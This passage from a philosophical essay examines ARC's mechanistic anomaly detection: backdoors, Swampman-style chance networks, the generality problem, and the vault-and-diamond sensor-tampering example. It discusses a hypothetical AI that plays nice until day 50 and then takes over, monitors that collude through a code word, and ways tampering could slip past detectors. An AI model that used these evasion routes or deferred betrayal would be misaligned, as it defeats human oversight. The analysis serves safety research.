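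The chance network is in the same position under a selected-effect norm. Training didn't select it for anything, so when it predicts a doctored picture, it neither succeeds nor fails in the Normal way.

ARC's test does not have this difficulty. Overseers who run the chance network on the trusted inputs will get the same outputs as from its trained twin, and the same π will explain them. If π does not cover a doctored picture from one network, the same is true for that picture from the other.

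A statistical norm can also apply to the chance network, despite what Millikan says about Swampman. She objects that "normal conditions" means nothing without a reference class, since conditions that are normal for people would not be normal for a deep-sea fish. Here the overseers can supply the class, for instance the network's own outputs on the trusted inputs. This uses the exception she allows for an observer's interests.

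The overseers might then keep the chance network because it did well, while discarding other random networks that did badly. On Garson's theory, something can gain functions by being retained when its rivals are not, so the network could begin to acquire them. The selected-effect verdict on a given output could therefore change without any change to the weights. ARC's verdict would change only if the overseers changed the trusted data or ε.

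Swampman is a serious problem for teleosemantics, the view that mental states get their content from historical functions. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason otherwise sympathetic philosophers did not adopt the view. ARC's criterion avoids this problem because it applies equally to models with and without ancestors.

Some philosophers doubt that the thought experiment works. Read and Allesøe (2019) argue in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* that the thought experiment ignores its own condition that Swampman comes into being suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Millikan reports biologists' complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when someone merely throws the right parts together. These doubts have little force against the chance network, because its weights are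 only a list of numbers.

### Whether historical functions do anything

A related objection is that historical functions have no causal effect. A heart pumps because of its muscle and valves, and a duplicate with no evolutionary history would pump just as well, so that history seems to contribute nothing now.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar demand by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a genuine representation must help to cause a system's behaviour. Researchers tested this on a network trained to play the board game Othello. When they edited activations that seemed to record whether each square was black, white or blank, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Such an experiment could not show that a historical function affects behaviour, because changing a network's history without changing its weights would leave every output the same.

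Defenders can answer that a history of selection explains other things, such as why hearts exist at all. For Millikan, copying and continued selection also explain why members of a species resemble one another, and so why a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one.

The objection has some practical force, since a detector can examine only the model and its inputs. If normality depended on training history, two networks could deserve different verdicts even if no measurement could tell them apart. But ARC's standard has the same problem, because the overseers' choice of trusted data doesn't affect what a finished network does either. ARC's standard is more convenient because overseers already have the trusted data, whereas they would have to reconstruct what training selected for.

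### A backdoor put in by training

Unlike the chance network, a trained backdoor has a history of selection, which seems to count in its favour. The Alignment Research Center recommends an experiment that trains a network to perform a task on clean data and, at the same time, to output large numbers on a second set of inputs. The backdoor hardly affects the clean cases. Christiano says any strategy for mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect it.

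Suppose that 5% of the training cases contain the trigger, and that a network without the backdoor has a loss of 4 on each of them. These cases add 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the average loss. Gradient descent can remove nearly all of that 0.2 by strengthening a pathway that responds to the trigger. If training is a form of selection, the pathway is there because it produces the attacker's output. When it responds to a trigger, it does what training selected it to do, in the Normal way. ARC's test still flags the output, because the pathway plays no part in explaining the clean cases.

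The verdicts also differ when the backdoor fails. If the network classifies a triggered picture by its ordinary features, the backdoor pathway has malfunctioned by the selected-effect standard, but the output passes ARC's test.

A defender of the selected-effect view might reply that this is the wrong history to count. The owners wanted a network that classifies pictures, and on Millikan's theory a thing can get a function from its maker's purpose. So perhaps only selection by the clean cases should count. This gives the overseers the verdict they want, but someone now has to decide which part of the history to use. The evident reason for leaving out the triggered cases is that the overseers do not trust them, so the standard again comes from the trusted data.

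| Norm | The chance network predicts a doctored picture | A trained backdoor responds to its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Abnormal if such processing is rare in the chosen population | Abnormal if triggers are rare in the chosen population |
| Selected-effect | No verdict, because nothing selected the network | Normal, because training selected the response |
| Explanatory | Abnormal, because π does not cover it | Abnormal, because π does not cover it |

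ARC's test agrees with the explanatory norm in both cases, provided that π explains behaviour on clean data. If π instead explained the network's behaviour on all its training data, it would include the trigger, and the backdoor would count as normal.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) again included training in its plans, but in a different role. Winer's overview for ARC describes a pipeline that starts by monitoring a network while it trains, to detect structure as training adds it to the weights. ARC would then convert that structure into advice for the mechanistic estimator that predicts how the network will behave.

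The main reason comes from cryptography. To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it still works but nobody can find out how. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe any algorithm can be obfuscated so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power would learn nothing from the code except what it outputs for each input.

The standard definition of this technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no such observer can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Even this weaker guarantee is a problem for ARC. Suppose one program adds three-digit numbers column by column, and another looks up each sum in a table with a million entries. A programmer pads the first with idle code until it is as long as the second, then obfuscates both. No such observer could then tell which program adds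 and which looks up its answers, although ARC's test is supposed to detect this kind of difference.

Winer thinks that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights like this, ordinary analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. He does not claim that ordinary training has this effect, but ARC wants a method that would work even against an adversary.

The hope is that structure is easier to recognise while the network is learning it. Winer gives two examples of what a network might learn: that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, and that a certain kind of position in the board game Go calls for certain moves. Whenever the network learned something like this, the estimator would receive it too. If the network later formed a harmful plan that relied on a scientific fact unknown to people, the estimator could still use that fact when estimating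 the risk of catastrophe. He thinks nobody could recover all of this knowledge from the finished network, but recording it during training is probably possible.

Winer's example of this kind of advice is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. Its weights are a very long list of numbers, but in principle a short program could generate them all. It would contain the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed (the starting value for a random number generator). The weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that outputs them is short. A typical random list of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

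Running the short program means repeating all of AlphaZero's training, so it is not much use to an overseer with little time. Winer therefore suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. A longer program might, for example, store a half-trained network and repeat only the second half of the training. The whole series could serve as the advice that points out the network's structure.

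He admits that many of these thoughts are half-baked. ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and he says that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Before giving this reason, the Alignment Research Center already hoped to save computation by building π alongside the network. One step of training changes the weights only slightly, so a similarly small change to a good explanation might keep it good. *Returning to ARC* still includes the bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could do both, though Christiano gives this less than even odds. According to the argument from obfuscation, a search that starts after training might be impossible, not just computationally demanding.

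The scope of π has changed as well. In the discussion under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a researcher who has returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, writes that ARC no longer chooses π to explain specific questions and now hopes to learn a single explanation of the entire model over the course of training.

Such a π should describe a trained backdoor along with everything else the network has learned. A detector would then have to check whether the parts of π that explain an output also help explain the trusted cases, not just whether π covers the output. The rule about plausibly good sets already does this in outline. A more complete π therefore makes the choice of trusted data more important.

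### History as evidence

A training record can help overseers discover what a mechanism is, but it does not make the mechanism normal. For comparison, the number 8,633 has only one prime factorization, 89 × 97. If someone multiplies two well-chosen 500-digit primes, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, but the person who multiplied them can keep a note. This historical record may be the only usable evidence of the factors, but the factors are a fact about the number and would be the same if it had turned up by chance.

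The comparison also explains why ARC can want a record of training even though, once we have the weights, the record adds no information about what the network will do. Extracting that information from the weights alone may take more computing power than anyone has.

The chance network has no training for overseers to watch, so they could not apply ARC's method to it directly. But if they had built π from a record of its twin's training, they could use the same π for both networks, because the weights are identical. A selected-effect norm does not allow this, because one network's history cannot give a function to an unrelated network that happens to match it.

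If a model was trained to have a backdoor, the training log might show a pathway for the trigger taking shape. ARC would treat this as evidence of a mechanism that the clean cases do not use, and so as a reason to flag it. Under a selected-effect norm, the same log would help to prove that the pathway was working as it should.

This distinction is least clear for AlphaZero, because a program that generates the weights by repeating the training looks very much like what Christiano called a teleological explanation. But Winer wants a short description of a process that would produce the network, whether or not it actually did. The same program would describe AlphaZero's weights equally well if someone had found them by chance.

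However, depending on a training record limits who can use ARC's plan. The plan would help developers who watch their own training runs. But the defender that Keenan and colleagues have in mind receives a finished model and knows nothing about its training, like most people who download one. The plan would help these people only if they could trust the developer's log, which would come from the attacker if the developer had planted a backdoor.

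## When do two outputs have the same reason?

Whether two outputs have the same reason depends on how broadly we describe the reasons, so even an honest and complete training log would not settle the question. For example, a model might behave well until it can seize power. On a broad description, it always does whatever serves its goal, so its good behaviour and its coup have the same reason, and a detector would never flag it. On a narrow description, the reason for each output includes the exact question and activations, so no two outputs have the same reason, and a detector would flag everything the model did. ARC needs a level of description between these two, which the word "reason" does not specify.

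### The plan to turn on day 50

Filan raised this problem with Xu in 2023, with the example of an AI that forms the same plan every time it makes a decision. The plan is to play nice until day 50 and then take over the world. The AI then checks the date and follows the plan for that day. On day 50 it uses the same plan in the same way as on earlier days, so Filan doubted that the takeover would be a mechanistic anomaly.

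Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days and that the developers then use the AI until day 60. He asked what argument could convince someone that the AI always behaves well in training. Inspecting the AI would show that it first checks whether the day is before 50 and will kill everyone if it is not. The argument therefore needs the lemma, or intermediate step, that this check always returns true. On day 50 the check returns false and the argument fails, so the detector flags the output without having to predict that the AI will kill everyone.

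The wording of the lemma affects which days raise an alarm. Xu's lemma, "the check returns true", still holds on days 41 to 49, so the AI passes on those days. "The day is at most 40" fits the training data equally well, but it would cause nine days of false alarms before the real one. Xu's wording seems better because the good behaviour depends only on the result of the check, so the more detailed lemma adds nothing to the explanation.

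Xu acknowledged that a detector that flags every changed constant will also flag harmless changes, such as a change in the year. Filan mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose users insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had done in its training. The conversations turned into arguments, so the change in the year affected much more than the date itself.

If a network handles the year like any other number, an explanation without needless detail may not need to mention the specific year, so an output from a new year could count as normal. But if the network has come to rely on the year staying the same, the explanation needs a lemma just like the one about day 50, and we can't tell from the form of the two lemmas which constant is harmless.

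### Coups, board games and meteors

In the day-50 case, one check separates good behaviour from bad, but Filan's other examples are less clear-cut. Xu argued that the AI journalist could cover a coup in Russia using its usual mechanism. Filan then imagined an AI in charge of the Russian army that had to decide how to respond when some of the troops rebelled. The AI might apply its usual general principles, but to a problem it had never considered.

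He made the same point about someone learning a new board game. A beginner at chess has to start thinking about tempo and position, although at a high enough level of abstraction this is the same kind of reasoning as before. But at that level, an AI that is always waiting for a chance to take over also reasons the same way before and after the chance arrives.

Xu called this an "extremely valid objection" and gave his own version of it. Suppose a meteor is heading for the earth, and an AI has to do something wild and unprecedented to deflect it. Xu asked how this differs from a case where an AI sees the meteor, realises that people will be distracted, and starts a robot rebellion.

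His answer was to compare only part of the process. In the vault, the detector could ignore how the AI arrived at its plan and examine only why the plan leads to a diamond on camera. If the AI had to beat the devil at chess to keep the diamond, its planning could be entirely new without being flagged. This narrows the problem, but the detector still has to determine whether two pictures show a diamond for the same reason.

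Filan suggested that the same reason would explain tampering with any number of sensors: the AI wanted them to show a diamond, and it is good at getting what it wants. Xu replied that mechanisms have to be "more detailed than that". Wanting a result does not guarantee that a particular action will produce it, so the explanation has to trace how the action affects each sensor.

He admitted that he found this confusing, because "the AI wanted it" does explain the result in a compelling sense. If the AI had only ever been trying to make the diamond appear safe, the overseers might not know whether their trusted data were clean. One idea was to start with a network with random weights, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, and ask whether the trained version gets the diamond on camera for the same reason as the random one. But that comparison also requires a standard for "same reason".

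### How deep an explanation has to go

Jenner, who works on detectors that do not depend on ARC's theory, accepts that a scheming AI has one reason for all its behaviour, which is to pursue its own goals. But he thinks an explanation of a particular output should also cover why the AI thinks that output serves those goals. He hopes that a sufficiently good explanation would have to mention whether the AI believes it can take over now.

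In one of his examples, AI systems monitor each other while secretly hoping to stage a coup. Their developers train the monitors to report fake coups, but this safeguard fails if the systems have a code word that shows when a coup is real. On the trusted data, what a monitor reports depends on whether it has spotted bad behaviour. During a real coup, it keeps quiet because of the code word. An explanation that mentioned only the monitor's goals would cover both cases, so the detector needs a more detailed one to tell them apart.

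To see what the extra depth achieves, suppose a model gives helping people a score of 10 and a coup a score of 100 times its chance of success, then does whichever scores higher. On the trusted data, the chance of success never exceeds 0.05, so the coup scores at most 5 and the model helps. Later the chance rises to 0.5, so the coup scores 50 and the model attempts it.

If the overseers ask why the model does what it rates highest, one explanation covers both the help and the coup. If they ask why it helps, the explanation must include the fact that a coup rates below 10, which is no longer true. The right level therefore depends partly on the question. ARC's function f lets the overseers choose a question, and a question about good behaviour seems to require the kind of explanation Jenner wants.

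But harmless models can change in the same way. A chess program may have kept its queen in every trusted game because it never rated sacrificing it as the best move. When the program later wins a game by sacrificing its queen, the explanation of why it keeps its queen fails, as did the explanation of why the other model helps people. Overseers can avoid this false alarm by not trying to explain why the program keeps its queen, but then they have to know in advance which regularities matter.

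Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that ARC can find a useful way to distinguish the usual reason from a different one. He thinks a schemer could betray people for its usual reason, because it always does what will help it gain power in the long term. It may also have committed small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, which would make the betrayal less novel. A narrower definition of "the usual reason" might catch the schemer, but he expects it to cause many false alarms in new situations. He allows that some definition may avoid both problems, but he never understood why ARC believed one had to exist.

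His doubt seems reasonable, because the calculation shows that a detector could catch a schemer whose good behaviour depends on a condition that never failed in the trusted data, but leaves open how often harmless models will break conditions of their own.

According to Matolcsi, ARC often studies a simpler problem in which the definition of an anomaly is clear. The overseers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they do not. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model does something different from what the slow one would do, regardless of the reasons. The detector has to find such cases without running the slow model.

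Matolcsi doubts that this makes a detector any easier to build. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as a search through every possible continuation, but he can't imagine matching parts of the program to parts of the search. He understood that ARC hoped to use the slow model through this kind of matching.

### The generality problem

Reliabilism has the same difficulty. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events that cause her belief happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this process belongs to countless types. These include forming a belief by sight, using the shape of a leaf to classify a tree, and identifying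 a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). The types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

Talking about mechanisms instead of processes does not help. Conee and Feldman ask whether the mechanism behind a black-and-white visual judgement is the whole visual system, the part that detects black and white, or only whatever was active in that part.

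"The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" sets three conditions for a solution: it must follow a general principle, give defensible verdicts, and judge beliefs by the reliability of the processes that produce them. The last condition rules out a theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Such a theory might give good verdicts, but they would depend on the quality of the evidence instead of the reliability of the process. Overseers would make a similar mistake if they sorted a model's mechanisms into "honest" and "scheming". That sorting requires a definition of bad behaviour, and anomaly detection was attractive because it would not need one.

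One attempted solution uses the narrowest type, which groups processes together only if they have exactly the same internal causes. Conee and Feldman object with the example of Jones, who believes that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, his narrowest type of process is perfectly reliable, although his belief rests on nonsense. Reliabilism with types this narrow would therefore accept bad reasoning. A detector with types this narrow would instead flag almost every new output, because a new output would almost never have exactly the same internal causes as a trusted one.

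Another proposal is that the relevant type is the one scientists would use in the best psychological explanation of the belief. Conee and Feldman reply that there may be no single best explanation. When a pot of water boils at sea level, a scientist can explain it by a law about water at that pressure, water at any pressure, or liquids in general. All three explanations are correct, and the most useful one depends on the purpose. ARC is better placed because it has a definite purpose, to separate tampering from safety. But it cannot pick the level of generality that separates them best, because it has no labelled examples of the tampering it fears most.

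Context can also settle which type of process someone means. Conee and Feldman describe a man who can start his old car in three ways: rolling it down a hill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. If he jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. They object that ordinary claims about knowledge rarely come with such a list of options. Overseers might be able to write one for a very simple system, but not for a large network whose π they cannot read.

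Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak", but later philosophers have kept trying. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* examines Juan Comesaña's proposal that any account of what a belief is based on would also identify the relevant type. This sounds promising in the day-50 case, since the good behaviour is based on the result of a date check, but someone could also say that it is based on the AI's plan, which never changes. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it is still an open question which response, if any, is satisfactory.

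Michael Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, but Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). Either way, ARC's criterion seems to have the problem, because it too judges a single event by the type of process behind it. But it doesn't need as complete a solution, because a detector can be useful even if it makes some mistakes, while a theory of justification should get every clear case right.

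### The same method and the same mechanism

Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in his 1981 theory of knowledge. Roughly, he held that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. He considered a grandmother who sees her grandson running and believes that he is well. If he were ill, his family would keep him at home and tell her that he was fine, so she would believe it anyway. Nozick's condition therefore implies that she doesn't know he is well, though surely she does.

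Nozick's solution was to hold her method fixed. If the boy were ill and she judged by looking at him, she would not believe that he was well, so she does know that he is well. This depends on describing her method as "looking at him". If her method is "using whatever evidence she has about him", it would lead her to believe the family's lie if he were ill, so she no longer counts as knowing.

Nozick counted methods as the same if they seem the same to the person using them. Becker and Black (2012), in *Methods and how to individuate them*, try to resolve an alleged tension in his treatment of methods. Even if they succeed, his test would be of little use to ARC, because watching a real diamond and watching a doctored picture seem the same to the vault's owner, and a network has no obvious counterpart to how things seem.

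Fischer's theory of moral responsibility also relies on sameness of mechanism. On this view, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds suitably to reasons. To test the second condition, one keeps the mechanism fixed and asks whether it would have responded to a good enough reason to act differently. Fischer compares his approach to Nozick's in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*. Fischer and Ravizza defend the version in their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, in *Replies* (2000).

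The philosopher Alfred Mele raised the case of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Only something like a raging fire would get him out. Fischer and Ravizza hold that the mechanism keeping Fred at home can respond to reasons, so he is responsible for missing the wedding, though perhaps not to blame. This assumes that the same mechanism would operate in the fire. If his fear of fire were a separate mechanism, his leaving would not be evidence that the one that kept him at home can respond to reasons.

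Michael Bratman asked how Fischer and Ravizza tell mechanisms apart. In their example, scientists secretly give a peaceful woman called Judith a strong urge to hit her friend. Fischer and Ravizza say that she acts from a "manipulation mechanism" that is not yet her own. Bratman pointed out that neither the way the urge now moves her nor the history of its implantation adequately defines this mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza conceded that they had no well-worked-out theory. They rely on "intuitive and natural ways of individuating mechanisms", and ask readers to check that they do so consistently.

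*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* offers a common-sense account to fill the gap. Such an account may be good enough for judging people, whose motives we discuss all the time. It doesn't carry over to neural networks, because no one has reliable intuitions about where one of their mechanisms ends and the next begins. For example, researchers found that a small network did modular addition using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. People might do the same sums by carrying digits, and the researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

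### Trading accuracy against length

A formal theory of explanation might set the level of detail without relying on intuition. It could prefer whichever explanation accounts for most of the behaviour in the fewest bits. The best explanation should then lie between "it does what serves its goal", which is short but predicts little, and a list of all the activations, which predicts everything but is very long. Such a rule could also justify choosing "the check returns true" over "the day is at most 40", if the detail about day 40 adds length without improving accuracy.

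ARC's plans contain parts of this idea. Xu would keep only the mechanisms needed to explain 99.9% of the variation in behaviour, and ARC would limit π to roughly the size of the network. But a π that large can hold a lot of detail, and neither number sets how much accuracy an extra bit should add.

Statisticians use a rule for this called minimum description length. They choose the explanation with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and the corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly. Suppose a network uses its main routine in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a slightly different one in the remaining case. Describing only the main routine takes 100 bits, plus a 10-bit correction for every exception. Describing both routines takes 600 bits and needs no corrections.

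| Trusted cases | Exceptions | Main routine plus corrections | Both routines | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 200 bits | 600 bits | Main routine only |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,100 bits | 600 bits | Both routines |

With 10,000 trusted cases, the explanation leaves out the rarer routine, so a new output from that routine counts as abnormal. The same output from the same network would count as normal with a million cases. The rule's answer is definite, but it depends on how much data the overseers collected. ARC could perhaps accept this, since its standard already depends on which data the overseers choose.

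A worse problem is that the shortest accurate description of the day-50 AI's behaviour in training is "it always plays nice". This omits the date check, and therefore the lemma that was supposed to expose the AI. The lemma appears in π only because ARC requires π to derive the behaviour from the weights, which contain the check. Trading off accuracy against length could therefore help remove needless detail from a mechanistic explanation, but it cannot replace the requirement that the explanation be mechanistic.

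### Features and mechanisms

Someone would still have to find the mechanisms in a real network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that mechanistic anomaly detection requires confidence about what counts as an individual mechanism. Individual neurons and layers are poor candidates, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and some representations may extend over several layers.

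Researchers have had more success finding features. Sparse dictionary learning describes a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. One item might be active when a text mentions a date, for example. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method identifies which items are active, not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms.

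In the day-50 AI, a feature that represents the date could be active on both day 3 and day 50. The rule that compares the date with 50 is in the weights. A detector that only listed active features might flag nothing until the check had failed and the AI had begun to plan its takeover.

Sharkey and colleagues think a detector might be able to detect anomalies without a deep description of what each mechanism does. But they warn that a network's knowledge and abilities could belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. If so, there may be several equally good ways to divide the network, and two outputs could share a mechanism under one division but not under another.

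## Which cause counts as the normal reason?

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide a network into mechanisms, each output would still have a chain of causes, any of which could count as the normal reason. For example, the diamond appears on camera because light from it reached the lens. The light reached the lens because the diamond was in its place, and the diamond was in its place because nobody had tried to steal it.

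In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Vaniver asked how the criterion could apply to an AI that invents a cure for an untreatable cancer. The trusted data contain no cured patients, so no patient could recover for the normal reason. Christiano replied that overseers want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but do not need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason. A detector should therefore allow new causes early in the causal chain but not late in it, and it needs some way to find the dividing point.

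### Three ways to keep a diamond on camera

The Alignment Research Center describes three routes to a picture of a safe diamond:

- Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
- Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Christiano thinks that ARC's test can probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence, but it may also classify a successful defence as different from a night with no robbery attempt. If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, a creative new defence is as unfamiliar as a doctored picture, and the detector would flag both as anomalous.

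Lowering ε got rid of the false alarms about cleaners, but it does not help here. Suppose π attributes 99.95% of the effect on the trusted data to quiet nights, 0.02% to clever defences and 0.03% to tampering. Neither defences nor tampering occurred in the data, but the network gives each a small probability. The overseers cannot set ε below 0.0003, because the test would then accept tampering as normal. At 0.0003, a plausibly good set of reasons can still leave out the defences, so the detector flags them.

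Matolcsi's nanobot case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* is an extreme version of this problem. The robber's nanobots grab the diamond, but the AI's own swarm shoots them down before they can take it out of the vault, and the diamond falls back into place.

Christiano sees some value in a detector with this fault. An AI could still carry out plans that no person understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. Flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to examine closely may also be enough to guard against a treacherous turn. But a vault that rejects every new defence will fail against a new kind of robber. He sees no way to fix this with only one sensor, because nothing distinguishes "the diamond is safe" from the other causes of the picture.

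### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics, which bases the content of mental states on their historical functions, has a similar difficulty. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes. In the wild, such things are usually flies, which are food. The brain state that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, it has made a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

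Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the detector's function either way, so its function does not determine what it represents.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, not correlations. This rules out side effects, such as the thumping of a heart. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this reply does not decide the frog's case, because the frog got fed by detecting something small and dark, and both the detecting and the feeding helped to cause the selection. Neander gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then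 climb higher, reach richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

Millikan chooses the cause that explains the benefit. The frog's prey-catching system uses the signal from its eyes, and in the past this system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. The presence of food is therefore part of the Normal explanation, and the signal means "frog food". Critics object that frogs also benefited only when the fly carried no dangerous infection and no crow stood nearby, so by the same reasoning the signal should also mean that these conditions hold.

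Neander chooses the link in the causal chain that the detector can respond to. A frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it, and the signal means something small, dark and moving. The same reasoning could imply that the signal means the light entering the eye, which is even further along the chain. She answers that the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

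The vault's owner needs an answer more like Millikan's, because a camera responds to a good fake the same way it responds to the diamond. But Millikan identifies the right link by what benefited the frog's ancestors, and ARC's test has no record of benefits to draw on. Philosophers have not agreed on another method. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites fourteen works that try to solve the indeterminacy problem, and argues that some of the most important objections to teleosemantics still have no satisfactory answer.

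### Two sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to find the right link by adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. An analyst could trace the causes of each reading backwards until the two chains meet. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, they meet at "the diamond is safe". If a robber doctors the camera and puts a weight on the plate, they meet only further back, at the robber's decision to tamper. ARC calls the meeting point the "earliest" overlap because it comes first when tracing back from the sensors, although it is the latest shared cause in time.

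ARC's version of this idea uses the covariance between the two readings. As a simplification, let S be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is not, let T be 1 if someone tampers and 0 otherwise, and let each sensor read S + T. If S and T are independent, then

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(S) + Var(T),

where Var, the variance, measures how much a quantity varies. Suppose the owner openly takes the diamond out one day in ten, so that Var(S) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the network gives tampering a probability of 0.00005, Var(T) is also about 0.00005. The diamond's safety then explains about 99.94% of the agreement between the sensors. The test has three steps:

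1. Find the parts of π that explain at least 1 − ε of the agreement on the trusted data. If ε is 0.001, each of these sub-explanations has to include Var(S) but can leave out Var(T).
2. Keep only the sub-explanations that also explain each sensor's reading separately in the new case.
3. From these, choose the one that explains the least of the agreement in the new case. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, flag the case.

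The second step protects the new defence. A sub-explanation can account for the picture only if it includes the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. It already includes the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, so it now explains that agreement too.

With tampering, by contrast, a sub-explanation of the two readings must include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate, but it can leave out Var(T), the fact that tampering makes the readings vary together. It then explains each reading but leaves their agreement as a coincidence.

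| What happened | How the sub-explanation accounts for each reading | Does it have to explain the agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Through the diamond's safety | Yes | Pass |
| A new defence | Through the diamond's safety | Yes | Pass |
| Tampering with both sensors | Through two separate links from tampering | No | Flag |

Christiano found this plausible for simple heuristic arguments like the one about the two pixels. ARC mostly set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

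Fred Dretske had tried something similar for mental content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into the low-oxygen mud they need to survive. The magnets might indicate the lack of oxygen or only the direction of the magnetic field. Adding a second detector, for light, would not settle the question, because the bacterium's signal could then mean "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske suggested that a signal has a definite distant object only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object, so that the list of nearer causes is never complete. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it can no longer learn.

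ARC's method has an advantage over simply adding routes, because it involves explaining why the sensors agree. A shared cause explains why diamond-like light and diamond-like weight go together, whereas the rule "diamond-like light or diamond-like weight" would cover either reading without explaining the connection.

Loewer's objection still has some force because a vault has a limited number of sensors. Suppose a robber leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight. The object on the plate now causes both readings. If π traces their agreement only as far back as "an object that looks and weighs like this is on the plate", the fake will pass. A third sensor that tested hardness could expose a glass fake but not a better one. Christiano's suggested toy experiment leaves out this difficulty because diamond-coloured objects fool the cameras and a different object with the diamond's weight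 later ends up on the plate. He does say that the real world offers far more relationships to use than two sensors provide.

### Half-finished tampering

A second repair also relies on agreement between sensors. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that ordinary sensor readings agree because they reflect one real situation, while doctored readings agree because someone designed them to. Half-finished tampering might produce readings that contradict each other.

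Matolcsi describes how a detector could use this. If the AI proposes to lock the door and block a tunnel, deleting one of these actions may let a robber in, but then every camera will show an empty vault. If the AI proposes to doctor two cameras, deleting one of these actions will leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. The detector would use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show after each subset of the AI's actions, and flag the plan if any subset led to conflicting images.

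This handles the nanobot defence well. If half of the AI's nanobots were removed, the robber might escape with the diamond, but the cameras would still agree that it was gone. The detector can therefore classify the defence as normal even if its training data contained no nanobots.

The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with only 20 actions has more than a million. Matolcsi does not worry much about this, because he expects a cleverer search could avoid checking every subset. His other objections in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* are more serious.

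An AI can tamper by hiring people or building another AI to do it. If we delete half of the steps involved in hiring people, they may not turn up, and both cameras will show the theft. If they do turn up, they will doctor both cameras, so the cameras agree in either case. Matolcsi understood ARC's answer to be that the detector should instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

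The method can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber attacks the cameras as well as the diamond, and the AI protects them all. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber may tamper with some cameras but not others. The cameras then disagree, and the detector flags the AI for defending them. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Matolcsi also doubts that the idea has much to do with ARC's theory of explanation. ARC seemed to add it after realising that the original test would fail in new situations, and nobody had worked out a concrete method. He is more hopeful about cruder experiments that delete parts of the input or add noise to a model's activations, but these do not require π.

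If no method can recognise tampering, ARC suggests in its paper on distinguishing mechanisms that we could make tampering harder than the task by using many overlapping sensors and closely supervising any attempt to delegate. ARC is wary of relying on this because a successful rebellion could alter the stored records of every sensor, and because it would be frightening to depend on defenders staying physically stronger than AI systems that wanted to tamper.

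### The right cause in the wrong way

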